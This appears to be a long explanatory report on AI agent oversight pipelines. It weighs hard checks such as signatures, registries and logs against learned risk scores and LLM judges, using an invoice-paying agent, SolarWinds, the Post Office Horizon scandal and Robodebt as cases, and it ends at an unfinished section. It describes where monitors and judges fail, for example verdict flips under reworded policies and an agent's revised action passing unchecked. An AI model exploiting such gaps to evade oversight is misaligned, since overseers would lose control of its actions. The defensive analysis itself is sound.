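# When AI Oversight Should Rely on Hard Checks and When on Learned Risk Scores

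## What an oversight pipeline decides, and on what evidence

An oversight pipeline is the sequence of checks, scores and reviews that decides whether an AI system's action or output goes ahead, stops, or waits for a person. Pipelines matter most for AI agents, which are language models that can use software tools to send email, change records and pay bills without a person carrying out each step. A pipeline can draw on facts that anyone with access can look up, such as a valid signature, a registry entry or a line in a log, and on trained models' estimates of how likely an action is to do harm. Its designers must decide how much weight to give each kind of evidence and what happens when the two conflict. Psychologists and payment companies faced versions of this problem long before AI agents existed.

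### An invoice

Suppose a company's finance department runs an AI agent that reads the invoices suppliers email in, matches each one to an order, and asks to pay it. The agent asks to pay an invoice from a supplier the company has used for years. Its request contains the payee's name and bank account, the amount, the invoice number, and an approval with a manager's digital signature. The agent cannot move the money itself, so the request goes to the pipeline.

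The pipeline can use the company's records to establish whether the payee's account is in the vendor registry (the list of approved suppliers and their bank accounts), whether an authorized manager signed the approval, and whether the log already holds a payment for the same invoice. It also has a classifier's estimate of the probability that the payment is unauthorized. The classifier is a model trained on past payments to distinguish legitimate ones from unauthorized ones, and it bases its estimate on the request and the emails around it.

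In business email compromise, a fraudster poses by email as an executive or a supplier to obtain a payment. IC3, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, puts losses from it at $3 billion for 2025, second only to investment fraud among the crimes it lists. The US Justice Department describes one scheme in which a Lithuanian man, Rimasauskas, tricked companies into wiring more than $120 million. Banks received forged invoices, contracts and letters supporting the transfers, which bore false corporate stamps and appeared to be signed by the companies' executives.

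The case assumes that the agent can only request payments. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns of a single AI that can create vendors, approve invoices and release payments. The registry lookup would then be checking an entry that such an agent might have written itself.

### Checks, scores and judges

The registry lookup, the signature test and the log search are hard checks. A hard check applies a fixed rule to a recorded fact and gives the same pass or fail result for the same input. The lookup compares the account number in the request with those on file for that supplier, and passes the request only on an exact match. The signature test uses the manager's public key to check whether the matching private key signed this exact approval, and then looks up whether that manager may approve payments of this size.

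A signature's value as evidence depends on whose key made it. In a design that Google published in 2026, an agent that handles refunds signs each refund request with a key that never leaves tamper-resistant hardware. This signature can establish which agent sent the request, but not that a manager agreed to it, which is what the invoice check has to verify.

A fixed rule can also be wrong. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes a system that writes its security policy as logical rules, notes that "determinism is not the same as correctness." If the company's registry rule compared only the payee's name and ignored the account number, it would give the same answer every time and approve payments to any thief who used a real supplier's name. Even a well-written check tests only a specific property, so its soundness and coverage also matter. A check is sound if no case that violates the property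 can pass, and its coverage is the share of harmful cases that violate the property.

The classifier's number is a learned risk score, meaning a number or verdict from a trained model that estimates how likely a case is to be harmful. Nothing in the company's records marks the new invoice as unauthorized, so the model infers the risk from features that accompanied fraud in the past, perhaps a hurried tone or an unusual amount.

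An LLM judge is a language model that grades or approves an output or action. Its verdict is also a learned risk score, though it may be expressed in words. *AgentTrust* (2026) reproduces the instructions for one such judge. The model takes the role of a security expert and rates an agent's proposed action on data exposure, system impact, credential risk, scope creep (an agent going beyond its task) and how hard the action would be to reverse. It must then return a risk level, a verdict, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a sentence or two of explanation. It is also instructed to flag only "genuinely risky actions", so it has to decide which risks are genuine. In the invoice case, a judge would read the request and the email thread and give its opinion on whether the payment is unauthorized.

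### Verdicts, thresholds and errors

The pipeline can allow the payment, block it, or send it to a person. Most published designs have similar verdicts under other names. *DreamGuard* (2026) uses pass, hold and block. It holds actions when the evidence is weak or when risk has built up over several steps. *AgentTrust* adds a warning to allow, block and review. The names can be misleading. In JevAct, a system described in *Think Before You Act* (2026), a flag delays an action and may improve it, but does not block it. JevAct checks an agent's actions before they take effect and returns a flagged action to the agent with an explanation. The agent may revise a record-changing action twice, and after that its next proposal goes through without another check.

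A pipeline usually turns a score into a verdict with a threshold chosen in advance. It blocks the payment if the score is at or above some value *t* and otherwise allows it. With two thresholds, payments that score between them go to a person. Thresholds also work on recorded facts. Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025), in *Google’s Approach for Secure AI Agents*, give the example of a spending limit that blocks any purchase over $500 and asks the user to confirm purchases between $100 and $500. The amount is in the request, so no model needs to estimate anything.

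It helps to separate the score from the decision, as *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) does. Its system scores how far an agent could undo a proposed action, from 0 for irreversible to 1 for fully reversible, and gives a sequence of steps the score of its least reversible step. A separate policy then approves, vetoes or escalates the action. Under the veto policy, the system refuses any action that scores below 0.80, while under an advisory policy it logs the same action and lets it proceed. Whether the score is accurate is therefore a separate question from whether 0.80 is the right threshold.

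Any threshold can produce two kinds of error. Blocking the invoice is a false positive if the payment was legitimate, and the supplier waits for its money while someone sorts out why. Allowing it is a false negative if the payment was unauthorized, and the money may be gone for good. Raising the threshold on a risk score reduces false positives but increases false negatives, and lowering it does the reverse. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) makes this point about scores for sensitive data. It also objects to thresholds in general, because turning a probability into a yes or no discards the difference between a case just above the threshold and one far above it.

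Over-blocking can prevent a model from completing useful work. When Kang and colleagues applied their veto policy to the model gpt-oss-120B on simulated retail customer-service tasks, its mean task reward fell from 0.455 to 0.213. A gate that lowers task reward this much needs a good justification, but the drop does not show how many of the refusals were mistakes, because task reward does not measure harm prevented.

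The number of errors of each kind also depends on the base rate, which is the share of harmful cases among all cases that reach the pipeline. Here, it is the share of payment requests that are unauthorized. The FBI's $3 billion figure counts dollars lost and leaves out legitimate payments, so it is not a base rate. If unauthorized requests are very rare, most of the alarms from even an accurate classifier can be false.

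An override is a decision that departs from what a score or a check prescribes. Suppose a payment should be blocked because the classifier's score is above the threshold. If an employee phones the supplier on a number the company has had for years, is told that the invoice is real, and releases the payment, the employee has overridden the score. Paying an account that is missing from the registry overrides a check. An employee can also override the pipeline by stopping a payment that had passed everything. Deciding a case that the pipeline sent for review is not an override, because the pipeline prescribed only that a person should decide.

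### Three contrasts that cross

People often conflate three separate contrasts when they describe the choice between checks and scores as one between rules and AI, or between machines and people.

One distinction is between evidence that is recorded fact and evidence that is inference. A signature can be either. A digital signature that software verifies against a registered key is a recorded fact. When a scanned letter has an executive's name at the bottom, like the ones in the Rimasauskas scheme, the reader has to infer that the executive signed it. A record can still be wrong. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, describes how British courts convicted hundreds of postmasters of theft or fraud over twenty years on evidence from flawed software.

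JevAct divides its work along this line. Code checks what the records establish, such as dates and amounts, while a model called Kev answers yes-or-no questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer asked to cancel a booking. The gate treats Kev's answer as a no only when Kev's probability of yes is 0.05 or less. In a single run on 50 simulated airline tasks, with GPT-4.1 as the agent, the success rate was 50% without the gate, 57.1% with Kev's questions alone, 68% with the code alone and 72% with both. Adding Kev to the code gained only two tasks, which is weak evidence that it helped. The results do suggest that checking facts in the records accounted for most of the improvement in that setting.

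The choice between fixed rules and case-by-case judgment is a separate one, about how evidence becomes a verdict. A fixed rule settles in advance which facts count, so it can miss others that matter. Barocas and his co-authors describe an automated assessment of how much home care a person needed. It had a field for foot problems, and the assessor entered none because the person was an amputee. Someone with discretion would have seen immediately that this entry defeated the purpose of the form. But discretion also allows two people with identical cases to get different answers, which fixed rules exist partly to prevent.

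The last contrast, machine against human, is about who or what makes the decision, and it is separate from whether the decision applies a fixed rule or relies on inference. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) explains the digital computer by comparing it to a human one, a person who calculates from a book of rules and "has no authority to deviate from them in any detail." A clerk who compares the signature on an approval with a list of authorized signatories does the same sort of job, applying a fixed rule to a recorded fact. The fraud classifier makes an inference, even though it is a machine.

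Every combination of the three can turn up in the finance department:

| Evidence | How it becomes a verdict | A machine does it | A person does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded fact | Fixed rule | Software looks up the account in the registry | A clerk compares the signature with a list |
| Recorded fact | Judgment | An LLM judge reads two log entries and decides whether they concern the same invoice | An accountant reads the same entries and decides |
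| Inference | Fixed rule | Software blocks every payment whose risk score reaches the threshold | A clerk phones the supplier whenever the score reaches the threshold, as the manual requires |
| Inference | Judgment | An LLM judge reads the emails and decides whether the request is genuine | A manager finds the emails odd and refuses to pay |

A classifier with fixed parameters can give the same number for the same input every time, and a threshold on that number is a fixed rule, so repeatability does not distinguish a hard check from a score. The number is a score because it estimates something that nobody has recorded.

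Who wrote the rule doesn't matter for this purpose either. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model, wrote JevAct's code checks from the text of the airline's policy, but the code runs without the model. Conversely, Barocas and his co-authors point out that people can apply by hand a rule that a computer learned from data, such as an instruction to police to patrol certain areas. Keeping a human in the loop therefore settles little, because the human might be looking up an account number or might be guessing.

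### When the check and the score disagree

The checks and the score often support the same decision. If all the checks pass and the score is low, the company pays, and if a check fails and the score is high, it does not. The decision is harder when all the checks pass but the score is high, or when a check fails but the score is low.

Suppose the account is in the registry, the manager's signature is valid and the log holds no earlier payment, but the risk score is high. The emails show someone who claims to be the chief executive pressing the manager to approve the invoice before noon. The chief executive may really be in a hurry, or a fraudster may have talked the manager into a genuine signature with the help of an accomplice at the supplier. The checks cannot distinguish these cases because none of them tests why the manager signed. JevAct's developers found a related gap. Of 101 incorrect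 actions in a labeled set, 42 passed every question drawn from the written policy, because those questions did not cover what the user had asked for.

In the reverse case, the account is not in the registry and the score is low. The supplier may have changed banks last week, and nobody has updated its entry yet. Or a thief may have copied one of the supplier's old invoices and changed only the account number. The two invoices look alike to a classifier that uses mostly wording and amounts.

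These disagreements have different consequences. If a high score stops a payment that passed every check, the company may delay an honest supplier, but it still pays only registered accounts. If a low score releases a payment that failed the registry check, the company can no longer say that every payment goes to a registered account, only that most do and that a model found nothing unusual about the rest. Díaz and colleagues give reasons to distrust either kind of evidence on its own. Fixed policies can block a legitimate action or allow a harmful one in circumstances their writers did not foresee, and models can be manipulated and cannot provide absolute guarantees.

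When a hard check and a learned risk score disagree, which should prevail? Does the answer depend on whether the check passes and the score is high, or the check fails and the score is low? If the pipeline sends the invoice to a person, that person may be able to make a phone call that the software could not, but will still have to decide how much a missing registry entry matters when the risk score is low.

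## What a hard check proves

How much a missing registry entry should count against the invoice depends on what an entry would have proved. The company wants to know whether a manager agreed to pay and whether the supplier owns the account, but a hard check tests only a record of these things. Several steps lead from an event to a conclusion about it: the event happens, a person or machine records it, the record stays unaltered, a rule tests the record, and someone interprets the result. The conclusion can be false even when the test works perfectly, because any of the other steps can fail.

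### Three checks on the invoice

When the manager approves the invoice, her software computes a hash of the approval, a short string that changes if any character of the approval changes. It then uses her private key to turn the hash into a signature. The pipeline computes the hash again and uses her public key to test whether the signature fits it. If it does, and if nobody can forge a signature without the private key, then someone with the use of that key signed exactly this approval, and nobody has changed it since. Concluding that the manager signed it also requires assuming that only she can use the key. If a thief intercepts the approval and changes one digit of the account number, the altered approval fails the test.

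A valid signature does not show that the goods arrived, that the account belongs to the supplier, or that the manager read what she signed. Malicious software on her laptop could use the key to produce the same signature. The signature also stays valid after the company has paid, so an agent that submitted the same approval twice would pass the test both times, and the pipeline needs the log to catch the duplicate.

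An append-only log accepts new entries but does not allow old ones to be changed or deleted. Many use a chain of hashes to make tampering visible. The log stores entry *n* with the value *h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ), where *e*ₙ is the text of the entry, *H* is the hash function and *h*ₙ₋₁ is the value stored with the previous entry. Changing an old entry changes its hash and every later one, so an auditor who kept a copy of a recent hash can tell that the log no longer matches it.

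This protects a record once it exists, but it preserves false entries too. The duplicate-payment check also relies on the absence of an entry. Finding no earlier payment for invoice 1047 proves that the company has not paid it only if every payment for that invoice is logged under the same number. A payment that a branch office made by hand may not be in the log, and if a supplier resubmits the invoice as 1047-A, the check will not find the earlier payment.

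The registry lookup proves even less about the world. A pass shows that the registry listed this account under this supplier at the time of the lookup, but the supplier may not control the account. If a fraudster poses as the supplier, reports a change of bank and persuades a clerk to update the registry, the fraudster's account will pass every lookup from then on.

### Soundness and coverage

A check is sound for a particular property if every case that passes has that property. The registry lookup is sound, almost by construction, for "the registry lists this account under this supplier", but not for "the supplier controls this account", because the fraudster who got the entry changed passes with an account the supplier doesn't control.

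Soundness is also cheap on its own. A pipeline that refuses every payment is sound for any property at all, since nothing passes.

To measure coverage, the finance department has to look at actual harmful cases. Suppose it finds that 100 of last year's payment requests were unauthorized and that 70 of those named an unregistered account. The property "the account is registered" then has 70% coverage, because 70 of the 100 harmful requests violate it. A sound check for this property would have stopped those 70 and passed the other 30. In general, a sound check for a property with coverage *c* lets through at most a fraction 1 − *c* of harmful cases.

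Coverage falls when fraudsters adapt, even though the lookup is as sound as before. Once they learn that unregistered accounts fail the check, more of them will try to change registry entries or inflate invoices from real suppliers. Last year's 70% coverage depended on the kinds of fraud attempted that year, so a designer who quotes it as a guarantee is mistaken.

Designers also face a trade-off between a property's coverage and how easily it can be tested soundly. "The payment is authorized" has a coverage of 100%, because every unauthorized payment violates it, but no lookup can test it soundly. "The account is in the registry" is easy to test soundly but misses 30 of the 100 cases. By the same measure, JevAct's policy questions had a coverage of roughly 58% on its labeled set of incorrect actions. Software tests have the same limit, since code can pass every test and still fail on an untested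 input.

### What a monitor can and cannot enforce

Some classes of checks cannot establish certain properties, however good the records are. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), the computer scientist Fred Schneider worked out which policies a program can enforce by watching another program run and stopping it when it is about to break the policy, a method he called execution monitoring. Firewalls and most operating-system access controls work this way. The monitor has information only about the steps of the current run so far, not about later steps or what the program would have done with other inputs. Execution monitoring does not include tools that analyze a program's code to learn about all its possible runs.

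Schneider derived three requirements from this. Because the monitor sees a single run, each run must satisfy or violate the policy by itself, without comparison to other runs. Because the run might end at any moment, the monitor cannot excuse a violation in the hope that later steps will make up for it, so a run that has violated the policy must count as a violation however it continues. And because the monitor has to act at some point, every violation must show after finitely many steps. If σ is a run, σ[..*i*] is its first *i* steps and P̂ is the test for a single run, the last requirement reads:

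if P̂(σ) is false, then P̂(σ[..*i*]) is false for some *i*.

A policy that meets all three requirements is a safety property. The term is narrower than ordinary "safety" and means only that some specified bad thing never happens during a run. Schneider proved that execution monitors can enforce only safety properties. He also pointed out that some safety properties cannot be enforced by any execution monitor.

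One of his examples of an enforceable rule is that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read" and "file read", and it moves from the first to the second when the program reads a file. After that, it allows every step except a send, and halts the program if it attempts one. The finance department could use the same design to stop its agent from emailing outsiders after it has opened the payroll. "Pay only registered accounts" is also a safety property, since a violation can be detected at the step where the agent asks to pay any other account.

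"Every valid invoice eventually gets paid" is not a safety property. The company might still pay an invoice tomorrow, however long it has waited, so no finite stretch of the log can prove a violation. Schneider made this point about a policy that no user is forever denied a resource, and noted that a maximum waiting time turns it into a safety property. A 30-day deadline would do the same for invoices. But a monitor that halts the agent on day 30 still leaves the supplier unpaid, so being a safety property is not always enough. Later researchers relaxed Schneider's assumptions. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), which develops a theory of enforcement for agents that use tools, summarizes work on monitors that can suppress or insert steps, and on the difference between actions a monitor controls and actions it can only observe.

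Rules against leaking information fail for another reason. Suppose the agent must not let one supplier's prices affect what it tells a competitor, and it emails the competitor an offer of $9,400. Whether the email leaks anything depends on what the agent would have offered if the first supplier's price had been different. The monitor can check only the run that took place. It can enforce a stricter rule, such as forbidding any email to a competitor after the agent has opened the first supplier's file, but this also blocks harmless emails. Schneider noted that execution monitors said to prevent information flow enforce a stricter rule of this kind.

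*Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) applies the theorem to AI agents. It classifies the agents' guardrails as execution monitors and argues that they cannot enforce purpose restrictions that depend on relations between runs. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports a related practical limit. Runtime monitors offered the best mix of practicality and demonstrated improvement, but their guarantees covered only one step or a short horizon, and no existing system reliably extended them to whole tasks at scale.

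Developers can prove more about a policy before any agent runs. *Tether* (2026) describes a policy engine for agents whose benchmark policy has 24 rules and many allowlists and exemptions. Its developers used a language model to look for proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. They proved that no finite sequence of actions allowed by the policy can break any of seven safety invariants. A language model can safely write such a proof because Lean rejects faulty ones. But Lean cannot check whether the 24 rules and seven invariants are the right ones, and the developers acknowledge that writing a realistic policy is tedious and error-prone.

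### SolarWinds: a valid signature on a malicious update

In 2020, thousands of organizations installed a software update that passed its signature check but contained a backdoor. The update was for Orion, a program that companies and governments use to manage their networks, and it came from Orion's maker, SolarWinds. Attackers had inserted the backdoor by breaking into the system SolarWinds used to turn source code into a finished program.

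According to the security firm CrowdStrike, the attackers' software waited for an Orion build to begin, replaced one source file with a version that contained the backdoor, and then put the original back. SolarWinds signed the finished program as usual. The company estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed an affected version. The attackers pursued only a small fraction of them further. In February 2021, the White House said that nine federal agencies and about 100 companies had been compromised.

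The signature check correctly showed that SolarWinds had signed exactly this file and that nobody had altered it afterward. The mistake was to conclude that the file was therefore what SolarWinds's developers had written. The attackers made their change before SolarWinds signed the file, and a signature doesn't protect against anything that happened earlier. The signature also helped the attackers, because customers had good reason to trust files with a valid SolarWinds signature and to install them promptly.

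SolarWinds could have checked the earlier step by building the program a second time on a separate, uncompromised machine and comparing the results. The backdoor would have shown up as a difference. Passing that check would prove that the program matches the source code in the repository, but the check would miss a backdoor that a developer had written into that code.

### Horizon: a false record

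At the British Post Office, the records themselves were wrong. From 1999, sub-postmasters, who ran local branches under contract, had to use an accounting system called Horizon. When Horizon showed that a branch should hold more cash than it did, the Post Office treated the difference as money the sub-postmaster owed, and often prosecuted. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* counts more than 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015, while Legal Cheek's *Legal presumption in spotlight* gives a broader count of over 900 wrongful prosecutions. Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* reports that a High Court judge found in December 2019 that errors in Horizon could have caused apparent shortfalls.

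Comparing the expected cash with the cash in the till is a good rule, but it gave false results because the expected figure could be wrong. Better protection against tampering, such as an append-only log, would not have corrected a balance that Horizon computed incorrectly in the first place, because it would have preserved the wrong number.

English law once required prosecutors to test this link. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 made a computer-produced document inadmissible unless prosecutors showed that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. Computer Weekly reports that the Post Office told a government consultation it found this requirement "somewhat onerous". Parliament repealed the section in 1999. From 2000 the courts instead presumed that a computer had worked correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary.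 The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sums up the presumption as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show otherwise.

In principle, a defendant needs only evidence that the software may have malfunctioned to rebut the presumption, and the prosecution then has to prove that it worked. But a sub-postmaster who saw an unexplained shortfall on a screen had no easy way to find the fault behind it. It is less clear how much the legal rule itself contributed. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* says there was no known sub-postmaster's case in which anyone had quoted the presumption. Courts and lawyers may have trusted the computer without relying on the rule.

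The presumption survived an attempt to abolish it in 2026. On March 10, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment in the House of Lords that would have admitted computer evidence only if nobody challenged it, nobody reasonably could, or the court was satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew the amendment in favor of changes to the rules of criminal procedure. According to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), Lord Arbuthnot drew on a minister's letter to point out that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and that Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols. He added that criminal courts in both countries still functioned, and objected that the procedural changes would leave the presumption itself in place.

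According to its *1 May 2026 minutes*, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee approved draft rules for ministers to discuss with the peers who had taken part in the debate. It had also considered the "potentially severe consequences" of having to prove in every case that a computer worked.

This is a reasonable worry, since almost every prosecution now involves digital evidence. The Ministry of Justice had suggested limiting reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and excluding evidence that a device merely captures, such as text messages and photographs. It put breathalyzer readouts in the second group, which is debatable because a breathalyzer computes its reading. Still, the distinction is useful for an oversight pipeline. A log entry that copies the text of a payment request has fewer ways to be wrong than one that gives a balance calculated from thousands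 of transactions, and a pipeline that accepts both without question applies the courts' presumption to both.

### Robodebt: a rule that turned an average into a fact

Australia's Robodebt scheme applied a bad rule to income records that could be entirely accurate. Welfare recipients reported their income every fortnight, because their benefit for a fortnight depended on what they earned in it. Services Australia, the agency responsible, compared these reports with tax office data. It says that when it found an unexplained difference, it calculated some debts from averaged tax office income. In effect, it divided income from a longer period equally among the fortnights.

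Someone might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and correctly report no income for the 13 fortnights on benefits. Averaging the annual income of A$26,000 over 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so the calculation shows A$1,000 of undeclared income in every fortnight on benefits. If the benefit was A$500 a fortnight and fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 (rates invented to keep the arithmetic simple), the rule would cut the entitlement to A$50 a fortnight. It would produce a debt of 13 × A$450, or A$5,850, even though the person owes nothing.

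The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that heavy public criticism had begun by the end of 2016, three years before the government stopped raising debts solely from averages. BBC's *Record payout for victims of 'illegal and immoral' Australian welfare scheme* reports total redress of about A$2.4 billion, including A$1.76 billion in debts that the government canceled or repaid and a later A$475 million in compensation.

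The calculation used no trained model. It applied a fixed rule to a recorded figure and gave the same answer every time, so it had the form of a hard check. But an annual total sets only an upper limit on what someone earned in a given fortnight. The average works as an estimate for people with steady earnings, but it fails for people who move in and out of work, who are especially likely to need benefits. In a preface that the *Tasmanian Times* (2023) reproduced, the commissioner called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology". The commission also found that the scheme did not comply with the income calculation provisions of the Social Security Act, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024) notes.

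A mismatch between two records is good evidence that something needs explaining, so the agency could have used the same comparison as a reason to ask for payslips. Robodebt went wrong by treating the mismatch as proof of a particular debt.

### Content credentials: when a missing signature means little

Checking signed media can work well on the files it applies to but provide little information about most files. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media organizations, publishes a standard for content credentials. These are signed records that accompany an image, video or sound file and describe where it came from, such as the camera that took it, the program that edited it or the AI model that generated it. The record includes a hash of the content, so validation fails if someone changes the content without making a new record.

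A valid credential has the same limits as the manager's signature. It shows who signed the record and that the file still matches it. A camera can sign a photograph of a staged scene or of another photograph. The signing device can also be at fault. In September 2025 a photographer showed that the multiple-exposure mode on Nikon's Z6III could put a valid credential on an image the camera had not captured. Nikon suspended its credential service and revoked the certificates.

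The larger problem is that most genuine files have no credentials. Many cameras and programs do not create them, and a screenshot or an upload to a website can remove them. A platform that wants to block deceptive images could block every file without a valid credential, but it would then stop most genuine pictures along with nearly all unsigned fakes. It could instead block only files whose credentials fail validation, which would let genuine pictures through but also any fake whose maker left the credentials off. This second rule can be sound for the property "no file carries an invalid credential" and still have very low coverage, because few deceptive files need to violate that property.

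The evidence in a missing credential depends on how many genuine files have one. Suppose 10% of the pictures sent to a newsroom are fake, and no fake has a credential from a trusted camera. If only 1% of the genuine pictures are signed, the probability that an unsigned picture is fake is

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.99) ≈ 10.1%,

so learning that the signature is missing has told the editor almost nothing. If 95% of the genuine pictures are signed, the probability is

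0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 69%.

The missing registry entry in the invoice case is usually closer to the second situation. If nearly every legitimate request names a registered account, an unregistered one is strong evidence that something is wrong, though the request could still come from an honest supplier who has changed banks.

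## What a learned risk score can tell you

In the finance example, the registry lookup would have passed 30 of last year's 100 unauthorized requests. Catching these requires a learned risk score, which estimates whether a request is unauthorized instead of checking a fact. The score's value depends on how common such requests are and on whether new requests resemble the ones the developers tested it on.

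### From a case to a verdict

A classifier learns from labeled examples. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes one that guards agents operating phone apps. Before each tap or keystroke, a model takes in the user's goal, the current screen, the recent history and the proposed action, and condenses them into a list of numbers. A small final layer turns the list into one number *z*, and the function 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ) converts *z* into a score between 0 and 1. Developers train the model so that harmful examples score higher and harmless ones lower. In use, the agent carries out any action that scores at or below a threshold, and a second model handles the rest.

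An LLM judge scores risk by answering a question. In *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security*, Wang and Gao (2026) had five models rate records of agents' actions (trajectories) from 1 (clearly safe) to 5 (severe or actual harm). A trajectory rated 3 or higher counted as unsafe. The judges' scoring guide specified that a user's consent does not make a harmful action safe, and that encountering a malicious instruction does not count as following it.

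### Calibration

A score is calibrated if it matches the frequency of harm. Among all requests that score 0.2, 20% should turn out to be unauthorized:

P(harmful | score = *s*) = *s*, for every *s*.

Calibration is different from the ability to tell harmful cases from harmless ones. If 1 request in 1,000 is unauthorized, a model that scores every request 0.001 is perfectly calibrated but useless for finding the unauthorized ones. Another model might rank every fraud above every honest payment and still give scores ten times too high. That does no damage if the company only compares scores with a threshold it has tested, but if someone multiplies a score by the invoice amount to get an expected loss, the result will also be ten times too high.

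Developers often give up calibration on purpose. For example, Feng and colleagues give harmful examples extra weight in training because such examples are rare. If a harmful example counts *w* times as much as a harmless one, the score that minimizes the training loss for a case with a true probability *p* of harm is *wp*/(*wp* + 1 − *p*). With *w* = 10, a case with a 0.1% chance of harm gets a score of about 1%.

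The probability of harm that a score implies also depends on how common harmful cases are. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) lists six test sets for agent safety with a total of 9,487 trajectories, of which 3,996 (42%) are unsafe. If a score is calibrated on a set where half the cases are harmful, a score of 0.9 means the odds of harm are 9 to 1. Where only 1 case in 1,000 is harmful, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 999, a probability of less than 1%.

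### When one request in a thousand is harmful

Let *b* be the base rate, *d* the detection rate (the share of harmful cases that the pipeline flags) and *f* the false positive rate (the share of harmless cases that it flags). The share of flagged cases that are truly harmful is

*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Suppose the company's classifier flags 90% of unauthorized requests and only 1% of legitimate ones. Of 100,000 requests, 100 are unauthorized, so the classifier flags 90 of those and 999 of the 99,900 legitimate ones. Only 90 of the 1,089 flags, or 8.3%, are correct. For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. A low score cuts the probability that a request is unauthorized from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10,000, but ten unauthorized payments still go out.

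Stefan Axelsson made this argument about detecting computer intrusions in 2000, and *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that people in the field still had no clear idea of how low a false alarm rate has to be. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) reports that a detector of malicious commands produced far more false positives than its developers had expected. The developers advised against simply tuning the detector to produce fewer, because it would then miss more attacks, and preferred to have human analysts sift the alerts.

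Whether these false alarms are acceptable depends on the setting. The finance department would make about 12 phone calls for each fraud it stopped, which is worthwhile if the frauds are large. An agent that takes 1,000 harmless steps a day would stop for about ten false alarms, and its users might soon start approving everything.

The base rate also makes accuracy a poor measure, because approving every request would be 99.9% accurate here. On a test set called MobileRisk, Feng and colleagues found that a general-purpose model acting as critic was 86.9% accurate but caught only 29% of the unsafe cases, and only 14% of its flags were correct. Their own system caught 76% of the unsafe cases but also flagged 54% of the safe ones.

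### How accurate LLM judges are

Recent AI judges agree with people on most agent records. *DailySafe* (2026), which tests AI models' awareness of danger in everyday situations, used Claude Opus 5.5 as its judge. The judge's safety verdicts matched manual ones on 269 of 300 records, or 89.7%. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), two annotators agreed on 128 of 160 records, or 80%, and GPT-5.4 matched their label on 109 of those 128, or 85.2%. Across all 160 records, GPT-5.4 matched 78.1% of the individual human labels, close to the rate at which the annotators agreed with each other. Part of the judge's measured error therefore arises because people who read the same record can disagree about whether the agent crossed a line.

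Agreement rates do not separate missed harm from false alarms. Wang and Gao report both for 5,219 trajectories from four test sets. GLM-5.2 was the best of their four text-writing judges. The last column below is calculated with the formula above, using the false positive rate implied by GLM-5.2's results and a base rate of 1 in 1,000.

| Test set | Trajectories | Share harmful | Harmful cases caught | Flags correct in the test | Flags correct at 1 in 1,000 |
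|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | 564 | 53% | 88.2% | 99.2% | about 10% |
| ATBench500 | 500 | 50% | 77.3% | 96.6% | about 4% |
| TraceSafe | 540 | 50% | 59.6% | 92.2% | about 1% |
| MCPHunt | 3,615 | 22% | 31.2% | 79.8% | about 1% |

The last column is probably too pessimistic for most companies, because test sets include harmless cases that look suspicious, and ordinary invoices should be easier to clear. The R-Judge figure is also based on only two false positives. The same judge caught 88% of harmful cases in one collection and 31% in another, so a single accuracy figure is a poor guide to how the judge will do on a new kind of record. JEV, a model that returns short structured answers, caught more harmful cases on average than GLM-5.2 (79% against 64%), but a smaller share of its flags were correct (77% against 92%).

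Judges also do worse on longer trajectories. GLM-5.2's F1 score, which combines the share of harmful cases caught with the share of flags that are correct, fell from 78.5 on trajectories of five to eight steps to 50.6 on those with more than 16. Some judges also fail to give usable answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was 98.7% accurate on ATBench500, but Wang and Gao counted only valid verdicts, which it gave for 151 of the 500 trajectories. A pipeline needs a rule for cases like the other 349, where the judge gives no valid verdict.

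The wording of a judge's instructions partly sets its threshold. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested four small judges on trajectories from two test sets. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, nearly all from unsafe to safe, as it should. But rewrites that three annotators had certified as equivalent also changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond the changes from rerunning the identical prompt. Between 18% and 43% of the flips under equivalent rewrites were on clear cases. A larger judge, GPT-5.6-sol, showed no excess flips under such rewrites, so this weakness may shrink with better models. Still, 31% of the flips it did make were on clear cases.

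The choice of judging method matters too. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared six ways of prompting and organizing judges, each with five models, on 931 phone-agent trajectories that experts had labeled, and found that no method was best throughout. Developers can avoid using a judge when a recorded fact settles the question. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) used a judge for 250 tasks but checked whether the agent's click landed inside the pop-up for 50 tasks with malicious pop-ups.

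### What conformal risk control promises

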